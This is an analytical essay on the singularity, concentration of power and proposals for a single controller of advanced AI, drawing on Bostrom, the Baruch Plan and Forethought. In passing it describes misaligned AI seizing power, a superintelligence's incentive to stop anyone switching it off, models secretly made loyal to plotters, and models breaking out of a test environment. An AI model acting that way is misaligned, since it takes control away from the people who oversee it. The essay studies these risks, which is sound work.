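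Governments outside the United States and China are trying to reduce their dependence as well. GZERO Media cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that state-backed AI projects in other countries increased fivefold between 2024 and 2025. By another estimate, independence would cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years, or roughly 30 percent of the EU's budget for that period. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has invited countries including India, Brazil and Canada to pool their computing power, which would spread the cost.

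Some of the leading companies have also agreed to outside checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX committed to forming internal safety teams and hiring external auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will choose their own auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the deadline. The commitments are voluntary, so a company could presumably withdraw.

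A company with bad intentions might well accept such an audit, because refusing would attract attention. Suppose 95 percent of companies without a plan for domination would agree, and so would 80 percent of companies with one. If a company were thought 10 percent likely to have such a plan, its agreement would lower that estimate only to about 8.6 percent. The audit's results could be much stronger evidence, because a guilty company would have difficulty getting a clean result if auditors were free to test its models for hidden loyalties and see who used the unreleased ones.

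### Do the predictions themselves serve a grab for power?

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay by James O'Sullivan in the magazine Noema, argues that predictions of superintelligence are themselves a way to gain power. O'Sullivan, who lectures on digital humanities at University College Cork, points out that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often the ones building it. By warning that it could destroy humanity, he says, they present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions by a small group.

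O'Sullivan argues that talk of AGI as inevitable greatly helps to concentrate control. If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, it seems pointless to ask whether people should build it, and the remaining question is who will build it first. Each company can then justify going faster by pointing to a less careful competitor. A forecast that AGI is five to twenty years away is especially useful, because the date is close enough to attract money now but far enough away to postpone accountability. The money draws researchers away from other kinds of AI, which helps to make the forecast come true. Meanwhile, politicians neglect people already suffering, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic management and badly paid content moderators.

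His description of how such arguments work is often persuasive. In 2018, Musk warned that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance" as he argued for a drastic expansion, and one of the two options he offered was to expand AI at his own company, Tesla. Brockman told Musk the same year that OpenAI's biggest tool was the moral high ground, but also wrote that winning would not matter if everyone died and that OpenAI should not destroy the world in a race. The private emails suggest that the founders believed much of what they said in public, although sincere people can still benefit from a story that puts them in charge.

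A prediction can serve someone's interests and still be correct. Drug companies profit from warnings about disease, but we check those warnings by studying the disease. O'Sullivan treats superintelligence as speculation whose predicted date keeps moving back. That position was easier to defend in 2025 than after a year in which AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The idea also predates AI companies, and Good and Vinge had no AI business to promote. O'Sullivan traces it to von Neumann and says he expected machines to improve their own design, but Ulam's account of his conversation with von Neumann doesn't mention such machines.

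Warnings can also hurt the people who give them by providing opponents with arguments for bans, lawsuits and strict regulation. Jedlička's social singularity depends on that reaction. O'Sullivan might answer that governments have mostly responded with rules about hypothetical future models, and that these rules trouble the companies less than stronger labour or privacy laws would. That is a fair criticism of many existing policies, but it doesn't show that the companies wanted the public to be afraid.

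His essay offers less evidence of intent than its language suggests. He says the shift of attention away from present harms is not accidental, but he cites no document in which anyone plans it. He says profit drives the companies, and he explains Altman's return in 2023 the same way, since Microsoft and the employees overrode the board when it threatened their commercial interests. If he is right, the evidence fits people who want to make a great deal of money and would rather not answer to anyone. They could end up with permanent power without having set out to get it. The remedies he proposes, such as publicly owned computing power and citizens' assemblies with real authority over contentious uses of AI, would reduce that danger whatever the owners' motives.

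## Arguments for and against a single controller

Some people propose putting the most dangerous technology under a single controller as a safeguard. Their argument has three premises: advanced technology will let small groups or racing rivals cause a catastrophe, only a single authority can prevent this, and people can hold that authority to account. If the last premise is false, the controller could do more harm than the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

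The argument supports a private owner much less than a lawful authority, whose powers come from rules that others made and can change. A company that controlled all advanced AI could also end the race, but nobody would have chosen it for that role, and it would answer mainly to its shareholders.

### Could small groups or rivals cause a catastrophe?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn and can't put back. So far they have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck.

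His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution reliably solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

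After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his main example, Bostrom changes this one fact of physics and imagines that anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and no punishment could deter them, the world would have about 8,000 such people.

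Persuading some of the willing attackers to change their minds would help little. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon, and the number might be anywhere from one to ten thousand. If each factor of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers lowers the risk by only about 7.5 percentage points. Bostrom's rough estimate is a reduction of 5 or 10 percent.

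The danger can also come from a few powerful actors with strong reasons to do harm. During the Cold War, each superpower eventually had missile submarines that would probably survive a surprise attack, so striking first made little sense. If those submarines had been easy to find, fear alone could have pushed either side to attack. Bostrom sees a similar danger in a race to superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing to someone less careful.

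Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) expects people to discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage cheaply. He thinks superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He admits that this is hard to argue in detail, because any route to catastrophe that people can describe today can be found without superhuman intelligence.

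The evidence for dangerous races is stronger than the evidence for recipes for ruin. The two superpowers had 70,000 nuclear warheads by 1986, and AI companies kept racing in 2026 while some of their leaders asked for slower progress. Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin. The open-weight model that broke into Firefox for about $1,000 shows that serious abilities are getting cheaper, but breaking into a browser is far less harmful than devastating a civilisation.

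### Would it take a single authority?

Bostrom argues that protecting civilisation from most kinds of black ball would require both extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

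Separate governments could each do such policing in their own countries. But if a single attack could kill billions, one state's refusal might endanger everyone, and somebody would have to compel that state to comply. Domestic surveillance does little to stop states from attacking one another, and Bostrom thinks it could even make such conflicts worse. Preventing them requires an agreement that no state can break. Bostrom accepts that a sufficiently dominant superpower could in theory impose one in an emergency, which would satisfy the second premise without any lawful authority.

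A single controller would be much less help against an honest mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one ingredient. A world authority without rivals could make the same kind of error with a superintelligence. It would have more time to check its work, but it would still switch the system on if everyone involved wrongly believed it was safe.

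Measures short of a single controller could deal with particular dangers. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that their customers would not need their own machines. Countries also cut their use of CFCs without a world government. The claim that only a single authority would be enough is therefore too strong, unless the aim is to protect against almost every possible dangerous invention, including those nobody has thought of yet.

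In his 2005 note on singletons, Bostrom makes a broader case based on coordination. A singleton could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could stop settlers from using up the resources of space in a race to claim them, and stop competition from pushing human evolution in a terrible direction. It could also prevent a state, a small elite or one individual from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. In that case, a lawful authority would protect against a private owner, but an elite that gained its lead before a singleton existed might form one itself.

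### Could people hold it to account?

The main hazard on Bostrom's own list is that the singleton might turn out bad. Separate states can turn bad too, but the existence of other states limits the damage. A badly run state may fall behind its competitors, or others may invade it. Its people can emigrate, foreign inventions can reach it, and the example of more successful countries can inspire reform or revolution. None of this would work against a bad singleton, because there would be no other countries, and good enough surveillance could make it permanent.

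Suppose that in any decade a good government has a 1 percent chance of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 5 percent chance of ending. In a world of many independent states, about one in six will be tyrannies in the long run. Now suppose one government rules everywhere, and a tyranny, once established, can never end. The chance that the government has become a tyranny is about 10 percent after a century and 63 percent after a thousand years, and keeps rising towards 100 percent.

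The same arithmetic can also favour a singleton. If independent states had a 2 percent chance in each decade of starting a war that destroyed civilisation, they would have only a 13 percent chance of avoiding one for a thousand years. The choice depends on whether a final war between many powers is more likely than the permanent capture of a single power. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either probability.

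Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. As a further safeguard, a surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties to operate, and show each official only the information they needed. These rules would last only as long as the parties stayed independent. He uses the term "turnkey totalitarianism" for a surveillance system that a government builds but holds in reserve, and accepts that building one is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

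Oversight would also have to keep up with the technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought imagines the past century's events happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. At that pace, a parliament that spent a year investigating an agency would face ten years' worth of new technology by the end. Forethought adds that agreements to share power may be feasible only before an intelligence explosion. People who already have overwhelming power have little reason to bargain it away.

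Accountability is the weakest of the three premises. Nielsen points out that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous in the hands of a tyrant or a doomsday cult, so solving the technical problem of obedience would make it more important who gave the orders. A lawful authority starts out answerable to courts, voters or member states. A private owner may answer to no one inside the company, but a government can still sue, regulate or nationalise the company, unless the company becomes more powerful than the government. A world authority has no government outside it to act as a check.

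### The Baruch Plan

The most serious attempt to put a dangerous technology under one lawful authority came in 1946. In March, experts advising the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international body that would control the raw materials for atomic energy and carry out all the dangerous work itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, toughened the plan and presented it to the United Nations on June 14.

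In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), Baruch proposed that the authority own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could research atomic explosives, so that it would know more than anyone who tried to cheat. Inspectors would have a fairly simple test, because any dangerous plant the authority didn't run would be illegal. Countries could operate research reactors and, to some extent, power plants under licence. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Baruch moved mining and refining to private industry, although the experts had wanted the authority to do both.

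The authority's plants and stockpiles would have been spread across many countries. The experts wanted this so that no country would hold a decisive share if the arrangement collapsed. The dispersal was a check on the authority, since the members could break it up, but it also made cheating easier. Baruch warned that a country that seized a plant might be able to build a bomb within 12 months.

He therefore wanted swift and certain penalties, and he insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, but a survey of Soviet resources would come near the beginning. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking it to reveal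 both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. Wallace also thought the dispute over the veto was meaningless, since other countries could go to war with a violator whatever the Security Council did.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, which was to ban atomic weapons first, destroy existing bombs within three months, and keep the veto. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, records that the talks continued until November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

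Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to give it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed what the Soviets most wanted to hide. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

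*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, takes the Baruch Plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the blogger Signore Galilei suggests that a powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is an example of the partial approach and is much weaker than the body Baruch wanted.

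The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is useful but limited. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies develop most AI and people already use it throughout the economy. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. The negotiators of 1946 could also point to Hiroshima as evidence of the danger they were trying to control.

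Some differences have become smaller since 2021. The leading companies now keep their strongest models private, and five companies own most of the world's AI chips, so inspectors would know where to start. But unlike uranium, an open-weight model can be copied, and inspectors could not recall the copies. The Baruch Plan is therefore better evidence about how rivals bargain than about what inspectors could control.

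### Restraint after the monopoly

The plan's failure led to a world with several nuclear powers, which Baruch had hoped to prevent. In Mint in September 2026, the Cornell University economist Kaushik Basu pointed out that atomic bombs were used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them. He argued that nuclear restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and other countries had the bomb, and that the same logic may apply to AI. He wants the United States and China to reach a global agreement, but sees no reason for the United States to go at full speed if they can't.

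The history doesn't fit his argument perfectly. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years but used the bomb only in August 1945, at the end of a war already under way. It then held back, even though it had no nuclear rival to fear. Later restraint may also have been partly luck. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, though some scholars think the risk was always very low.

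Restraint also depended on each side's ability to retaliate, and advanced AI might take that ability away from the weaker side. Two AI powers would then be less stable than two nuclear powers with submarines. Basu's comparison supports having more than one power only if each can survive an attack by the others.

It works better as a warning about unchecked owners. He thinks a handful of very rich people using AI to set up an Orwellian global state is a more realistic future than rogue AI, and he wants to tax their fortunes before they can do it. American voters could have removed Truman at the next election even while the country had no nuclear rival, but a private owner of the most powerful AI would face neither voters nor rivals.

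### Who would hold power under current proposals

In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, a 2024 post on dw2, David Wood compares four choices by how many organisations could legally develop what might become superintelligence:

1. Many organisations may do so, but they should take much more care.
2. Only one organisation in the world may do so.
3. Nobody may take specific steps towards superintelligence until it is clear how to make it safe.
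4. Nobody may make any major improvement to AI until it is clear that this won't lead to superintelligence.

Wood expects some of the many developers to cut corners because they fear losing the race. Supporters of a single organisation argue that a pause cannot last, because more groups will be able to build a superintelligence as hardware and software improve. They think a carefully chosen team should therefore build it first, under expert scrutiny. Wood replies that even this team could lose control. He also thinks a pause could last longer than its critics expect, because narrow AI could help monitor it, and people would have less reason to cheat if limited AI was already giving them most of what they wanted.

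He would start with a pause on superintelligence, then move to a single organisation if the science of intelligence went well, or to the stricter pause if it went badly. The United States and China would both have to take part, and countries that gave up some of their ambitions would receive a guaranteed share of the benefits.

That starting point has become harder to reach. Wood's suggested rules come from *A Narrow Path*, a proposal by ControlAI, and would prohibit AI systems that can break out of their environment or improve other AI systems at machine speed. In 2024 they would mainly have restricted future systems. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment and AI has taken over a growing share of AI research, so the rules might now require companies to restrict or withdraw systems they already use.

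The table separates the kinds of single controller, because "one organisation" could mean a company, a government or an international body.

| Proposal | Who would hold power | What could remove them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many careful developers | Company heads and the governments that regulate them | Competitors, courts and voters |
| One private owner | The owner | A government, until the owner outgrows it |
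| One national project | The leaders of that country | Elections and courts at home, if they still work; rival states |
| One international project | The member states, or the project's managers if the members can't follow its work | Members that withdraw their money, chips and data centres |
| Ban on superintelligence | The states and inspectors that enforce it | Withdrawal by a major power, or a successful secret project |
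| Pause on all new AI | The same enforcers, with much more to police | The same, with stronger temptations to leave |

A single national project would end the race between that country's companies but not the race between countries, and other countries might speed up in response. It would also make a coup easier in one respect, because plotters who secretly made the project's AI loyal to themselves would face no equally strong system in the country that could expose them.

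Forethought's recommendations in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* weigh against such a project. To prevent an extreme concentration of power, the paper recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best AI, both within and between countries. An international project could meet much of this condition if its members hosted the hardware, as they would have hosted Baruch's plants, and could each shut down their own part. This would be much harder for a national project. Wide access is also risky, though, because the small groups in Bostrom's argument might get it too.

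A ban on superintelligence for everyone would require less trust in any one controller, since its enforcers would have no superintelligence either. Basu doubts that bans or pauses will work while each company acts alone, because every company does better by continuing, whatever the others do. If governments did enforce a ban, today's leading companies would keep their lead in permitted AI but could not use superintelligence to make that lead overwhelming. The greatest danger would come from a secret project that succeeded, because everyone else would have obeyed the ban and be too far behind to catch up.

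## Whether the categories hold up

Every proposal for a single controller assumes that people can predict who would hold power once superintelligence arrives. Vinge's claim that nobody can see past that point seems to rule this out. If he was right, the end states in the table might only be guesses.

### Listing what nobody can predict

Even if the outcome were completely unpredictable, the rows of the table could still be right, though we couldn't say how likely each one is. Someone who has no idea who will win an election can still list the candidates. Similarly, we can say that one person, a few people, many people, an AI or nobody will have the final say, without knowing which.

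Bostrom doubted that the future would be so unpredictable. In his comments on Vinge's essay, reprinted in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), he treated unpredictability as a separate claim, which could be false even if progress became extremely fast and produced superintelligence. He pointed out that if nothing could be known about the later world, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well. He also predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several independent powers were competing, economics would explain some of their behaviour.

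In the mailing-list discussion that followed, Hal Finney (1998) compared people to ants. Ants cannot understand our mental lives, but they can predict some of what we do. People might likewise draw simple conclusions about far superior minds, as long as the conclusions concerned things people can understand.

Rulers are harder to count than they seem. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a scenario in which Stalin uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. That government would have thousands of officials but, in a sense, one ruler. For the people it governed, the important number would be how many rulers might break with the others and look for allies. By that measure, recent copies would probably count as one ruler, but copies that had lived apart for fifty years might not.

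Broad features are therefore easier to predict than details, and the number of rulers is somewhere in between. The best evidence about that number comes from before the singularity, such as who owns the chips and whose orders the AI obeys. That evidence is useful for the first few years after the singularity and then gets weaker.

### Four test cases

Another objection is that the versions of the singularity overlap too much to classify anything. We can test this by applying them to four imaginary societies, though the answers depend partly on whose definition we use. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) describes the singularity as a point after which the development of AI is out of human control and hard to predict. Good's intelligence explosion, however, could happen even if the machines remained under human control.

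| Society | Technological | Human | Economic | Power-concentration | Final say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A board controls an obedient superintelligence while elections continue | Yes for Good, no for Müller | No | Probably | Only if voters can't overrule the board | A few or many |
| A small enhanced elite rules | Yes for Vinge, no if only machines count | Yes, for the elite | Only if machines do the work | Yes, if nobody can remove the elite | A few |
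| An elected world government holds all advanced AI | Yes, if the AI is superintelligent | No | Depends on how much work the AI does | No, while elections work | Many |
| People own everything while AI makes every decision | Yes | No | Partly | No | AI, or many if the owners can overrule it |

Jedlička's social singularity has no column, because it depends on why people acted and the descriptions don't include their reasons.

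The board's position depends on what would happen if voters elected a government that ordered it to hand over the superintelligence. If the board had to comply, it would be running a very powerful company under the law. If it could refuse, elections would continue but a power-concentration singularity would already have happened. People outside the board might not know which was true until a government gave the order.

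The enhanced elite counts as a technological singularity for Vinge, since two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence involve enhancing people. It is less clearly a human singularity, because if a thousand people become superintelligent and eight billion do not, humanity as a whole has hardly changed. A writer who calls it one should say how many people have to become superintelligent for the term to apply.

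Two ways of sorting end states conflict most sharply over an elected world government. Bostrom would call it a singleton, as he would a world dictatorship, but sorting by who has the final say puts it with ordinary democracies. Both classifications are useful. Calling it a singleton makes clear that no foreign power could help if the elections stopped working, while grouping it with democracies shows that they work now.

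In the last society, owning something no longer means controlling it. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave Robert Wiblin the example of kings who began with absolute power, owning everything, and ended as figureheads with very little room to act. The owners in this society might be in the same position. They would have the final say only if they could dismiss the AI and run things without it, or replace it with another. The society also fits only half of Wood's economic singularity, because people's labour has lost its value but they still own the capital, and there are no oligarchs.

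Overlap between the columns is a minor problem if we treat the versions as answers to separate questions, such as whose intelligence grew, who does the work and whom nobody can remove. One society can then fit several versions at once. Conflicts within a single column are more serious because they come from rival definitions, and more facts about the society wouldn't settle them.

Such conflicts can occur even within a single article. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* uses "singularity" both for the merger of people with superintelligent machines and for "human subjugation by uncaring machines". The second could come from ordinary automation, without any AI that matched people in every ability. The article warns, for example, of AI systems that control large networks, set their own goals and cut off anyone who doesn't comply. It considers the merger unlikely and the subjugation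 a disturbing threat, so a reader who remembered only its opinion of "the singularity" could easily apply that opinion to the wrong scenario.

### Rule by AI and rule by a few people

The table of end states has separate rows for rule by AI and rule by a few people. The difference might not matter much to the people they governed, who could remove neither. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) illustrates this with "When the Yogurt Took Over", an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots*. A laboratory accident creates a superintelligent yogurt, which gives the US government a plan to eliminate the national debt and warns that it must be followed exactly. The government fails to do so and the economy collapses. The yogurt, which had expected this failure all along, demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue plan.

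Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, suggests that the yogurt, which most viewers take to be AI, is the human elite that will come out of the AI revolution with new forms of power. He thinks rule by such an elite "may not be much better than AI Armageddon". Elites that no longer depended on other people's work would have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income. If machines could provide the same services with less energy, they might eventually see no reason for the masses to exist. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, but it shows that human rulers could also threaten most people's survival.

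*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents these two dangers as a dilemma. If an artificial general intelligence is misaligned, it may take over. If it is fully aligned, it pursues human goals, so some humans control it and have more power than anyone before them. According to the paper, it is plausible that nobody can be trusted with that much power. Better alignment would therefore make a takeover by the AI less likely but misuse more likely, unless somebody also changed who controlled it.

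In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that AI rule would be less bad than human rule, though he calls the piece a rough note. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely. He expects an average AI to live up to human moral standards better than an average person does. But neither an average AI nor an average person would seize power, so the comparison has to be between the AIs and people that would.

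Even if AI systems have better values than people on average, the AI systems that seize power can have worse values than the people who would. Suppose we score values, with higher scores being better, and people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose AI systems average 60, but with a standard deviation of 30 because we are much less sure what future systems will value. If both follow a normal distribution and only those who score below 30 seize power, the people who seize power average about 26 and the AI systems that do so average about 14.

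Davidson accepts that this effect is a reason to worry more about AI, but he thinks the cut-off is partly misleading. Whether an AI seizes power may depend mainly on how strongly it is disposed to cooperate and obey the law, and only a little on what it ultimately wants. If the two were completely unrelated, the systems that took over would still average 60. He also expects people who seize power to be unusually narcissistic or ruthless, and more likely than an AI to act from sadism or revenge.

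He also gives a reason to doubt his own conclusion. Future systems may do most of their training on automated tasks such as programming, where they are rewarded for succeeding, whether or not they are kind. Systems trained this way might use the future for things that have almost no value to people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a badly aligned superintelligence could pursue goals no human wants, and would have a strong incentive to stop anyone from switching it off.

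In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that AI rule is much more likely than human rule to end in extinction. Almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, the commenter said, and most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if they only want to be feared. As long as some people survive under a tyrant, things might improve again. Another commenter replied that no human has ever had absolute power. Hitler still needed other people's cooperation, and a dictator who didn't need it might replace people with AI companions that were funnier, friendlier and smarter.

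That reply weakens the claim that human rulers would keep people alive, but the two kinds of rule are still not equivalent. A human ruler's wishes are at least familiar, so we have some idea of what that ruler might do or accept in a bargain. The precautions also differ, since better alignment protects against an AI that wants power for itself, while preventing human rule requires checks on the people who give the orders. The two rows are therefore worth keeping, although the distinction is little help in judging how free anyone else would be.

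### Does history settle?

The term "end state" implies that history eventually settles, but so far it never has. Forethought responds by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. History has not settled partly because rulers die, cannot fully control what the next generation believes, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. Advanced AI could remove all three limits.

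For example, a power that dominated the world could write a constitution and train an AI to enforce it. All military and police robots would obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that didn't. The rulers would keep copies of the original AI in several places. Whenever the working version learned something new, they could load an original copy and ask it whether the working version was still faithful.

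The fall of many regimes that tried to entrench themselves is weaker evidence against permanence than it looks, because some fell for reasons that wouldn't apply to a ruler who could live indefinitely and had no foreign rivals. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake, but her policy ended when she died, and her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Catholic Mass. Pol Pot took over Cambodia in the mid-1970s and lost it in 1979 when Vietnam, a stronger neighbour, invaded. Some purges also succeeded with much cruder tools than such a ruler would have. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

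The end of the Soviet Union is a better argument against permanence. It collapsed after reforms that its own leaders had begun, and no invader defeated it. Leaders could also change their minds after a singularity, unless they had given up the power to do so or altered their own minds to prevent it.

Hanson doubts that immortality would keep anyone's values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his response to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that cities, nations and companies can outlive any person, yet their values often change a lot. Software is immortal too, but it changes and decays. He thinks only a very sudden takeover by a single AI comes close to producing permanent rule, and he considers such a takeover unlikely. A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* objected that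 designing new beings and letting people edit their own minds would make society less stable.

The checks with stored copies are meant to prevent such drift, but after five hundred years the original AI might not understand the world it had to judge. It would have to learn about that world, and learning could cause the drift the check was supposed to detect. The technology for editing a mind to make it loyal could also be used to make it rebel, so it would stabilise a society only if the rulers controlled who used it.

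Rulers could build up to permanent control in stages. In what Forethought calls lock-in escape velocity, a government that can secure itself for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. After ten such terms it would have ruled for more than 10,000 years. But if it had a 10 percent chance of failing in each term, it would have only about a 35 percent chance of lasting that long, and it would eventually fall. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved with every term, the government would have about an 81 percent chance of never falling. Permanence therefore requires rulers to keep getting better at holding power, and nobody knows whether they could.

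It can also be unclear for whom a locked-in arrangement is irreversible. A world dictator might choose to give up power that nobody else could take away. Forethought finds "lock-in" an awkward term for this reason. Under the best definition it knows, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, a feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome falls significantly. A dictatorship that might still reform could count as a lock-in under this definition, because it has made most other futures much less likely.

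MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the long-run future by about a third, so most of it would remain. If "end state" means that nothing will ever change, the term is therefore too strong for most of the entries in the table. But an arrangement that lasted a thousand years would still be an end state for everyone alive at its beginning, so it is usually more informative to say how long an arrangement might last and what could end it.

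### Should anyone keep the word?

Some critics would rather drop the word "singularity". During the 1998 exchange, Hanson complained that many people saw a big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Discussions quickly became lists of possibilities, and no single view received enough criticism to make progress. He tried to get everyone to discuss Vinge's version, but many preferred to talk about their own.

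Eden thinks the careful accounts have more in common than this suggests, and reduces them to acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. That is a reasonable definition of the technological singularity and of the version in which people become superintelligent, but it excludes a surveillance state that gains permanent power with ordinary AI. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose argument Eden considers powerful, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but not discontinuity. He sees no reason to think the next step will matter more on a cosmic scale than earlier increases in complexity. This is a good objection to treating the singularity as unique in the history of the universe, but it is less relevant to politics, because a change can matter enormously to the people living through it without being unusual on that scale.

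Müller complains that nobody has examined the assumptions behind the singularity in detail. Kurzweil and Bostrom, for example, seem to assume that intelligence is a single quantity, so that any two minds can be ranked. One answer is to define superintelligence as superiority in practically every field, which does not require a common scale. A machine that was better than people at research, persuasion and war would be dangerous even without an overall score. Müller thinks even people who consider a singularity very unlikely should discuss it, because they might be wrong and the stakes are so high.

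He also notes the religious undertones of a debate about all-knowing beings, a last day and immortality. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, goes further and calls the singularity a secular salvation for technology executives. He compares its forecasters to Harold Camping, the evangelist who predicted that the world would end on May 21, 2011, and moved the date to October when it didn't. In a related criticism from the 1990s, which Damien Broderick quoted in his comments on Vinge, Sandberg argued that calling the world after the singularity unknowable ends inquiry in the same way as calling something the will of God, and that it makes many people feel helpless.

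A religious flavour may explain an idea's appeal, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. The charge is also much stronger against some versions than others. Kurzweil promises freedom from death through merger, and Davis defines the singularity as a total merger of that kind. Good's feedback loop involves no such promise, and researchers can now measure parts of it. Most people get no salvation in the power-concentration version. The comparison with Camping has also become less convincing, since Vinge gave a range of dates in 1993 and never had to move it.

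Davis's question, whose singularity it would be, is better than his comparison. He argues that companies use the development of general AI to establish the corporation as the highest authority over social life, and that talk of an inevitable singularity hides this. He says that futurists and executives who hope to overcome death don't say who else will be allowed to, or who will choose them. He was writing in 2021, when he could still say that AI systems could not work without human intervention, and his question has become more urgent as they have become more capable.

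The word can also do harm if people believe the singularity has already happened. Hassani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, worries less about the singularity itself than about institutions that act as though it had arrived and hand important decisions to systems that are still limited and brittle. An official who heard Altman and Musk announce the singularity in July might trust an AI's recommendation on a benefits claim more than its record justified.

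Plainer terms would avoid much of this confusion. Depending on the case, a writer could say "superintelligence", "self-improving AI", "human enhancement", "mass unemployment" or "permanent oligarchy". Each names something people can check for separately, and evidence for one would no longer seem to support the others. Faster AI research, for instance, would not seem to show that people will soon become immortal. People would also find it harder to announce that "the singularity" had begun without saying what had changed.

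Most of these terms, however, leave out the threshold. "Human enhancement" covers a slightly better memory as well as a new kind of mind, and "mass unemployment" might end with the next economic recovery. "AI takeover" suggests a sudden event, which obscures the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Dropping the word "singularity" would also make it harder to find and follow a debate that has used it for decades.
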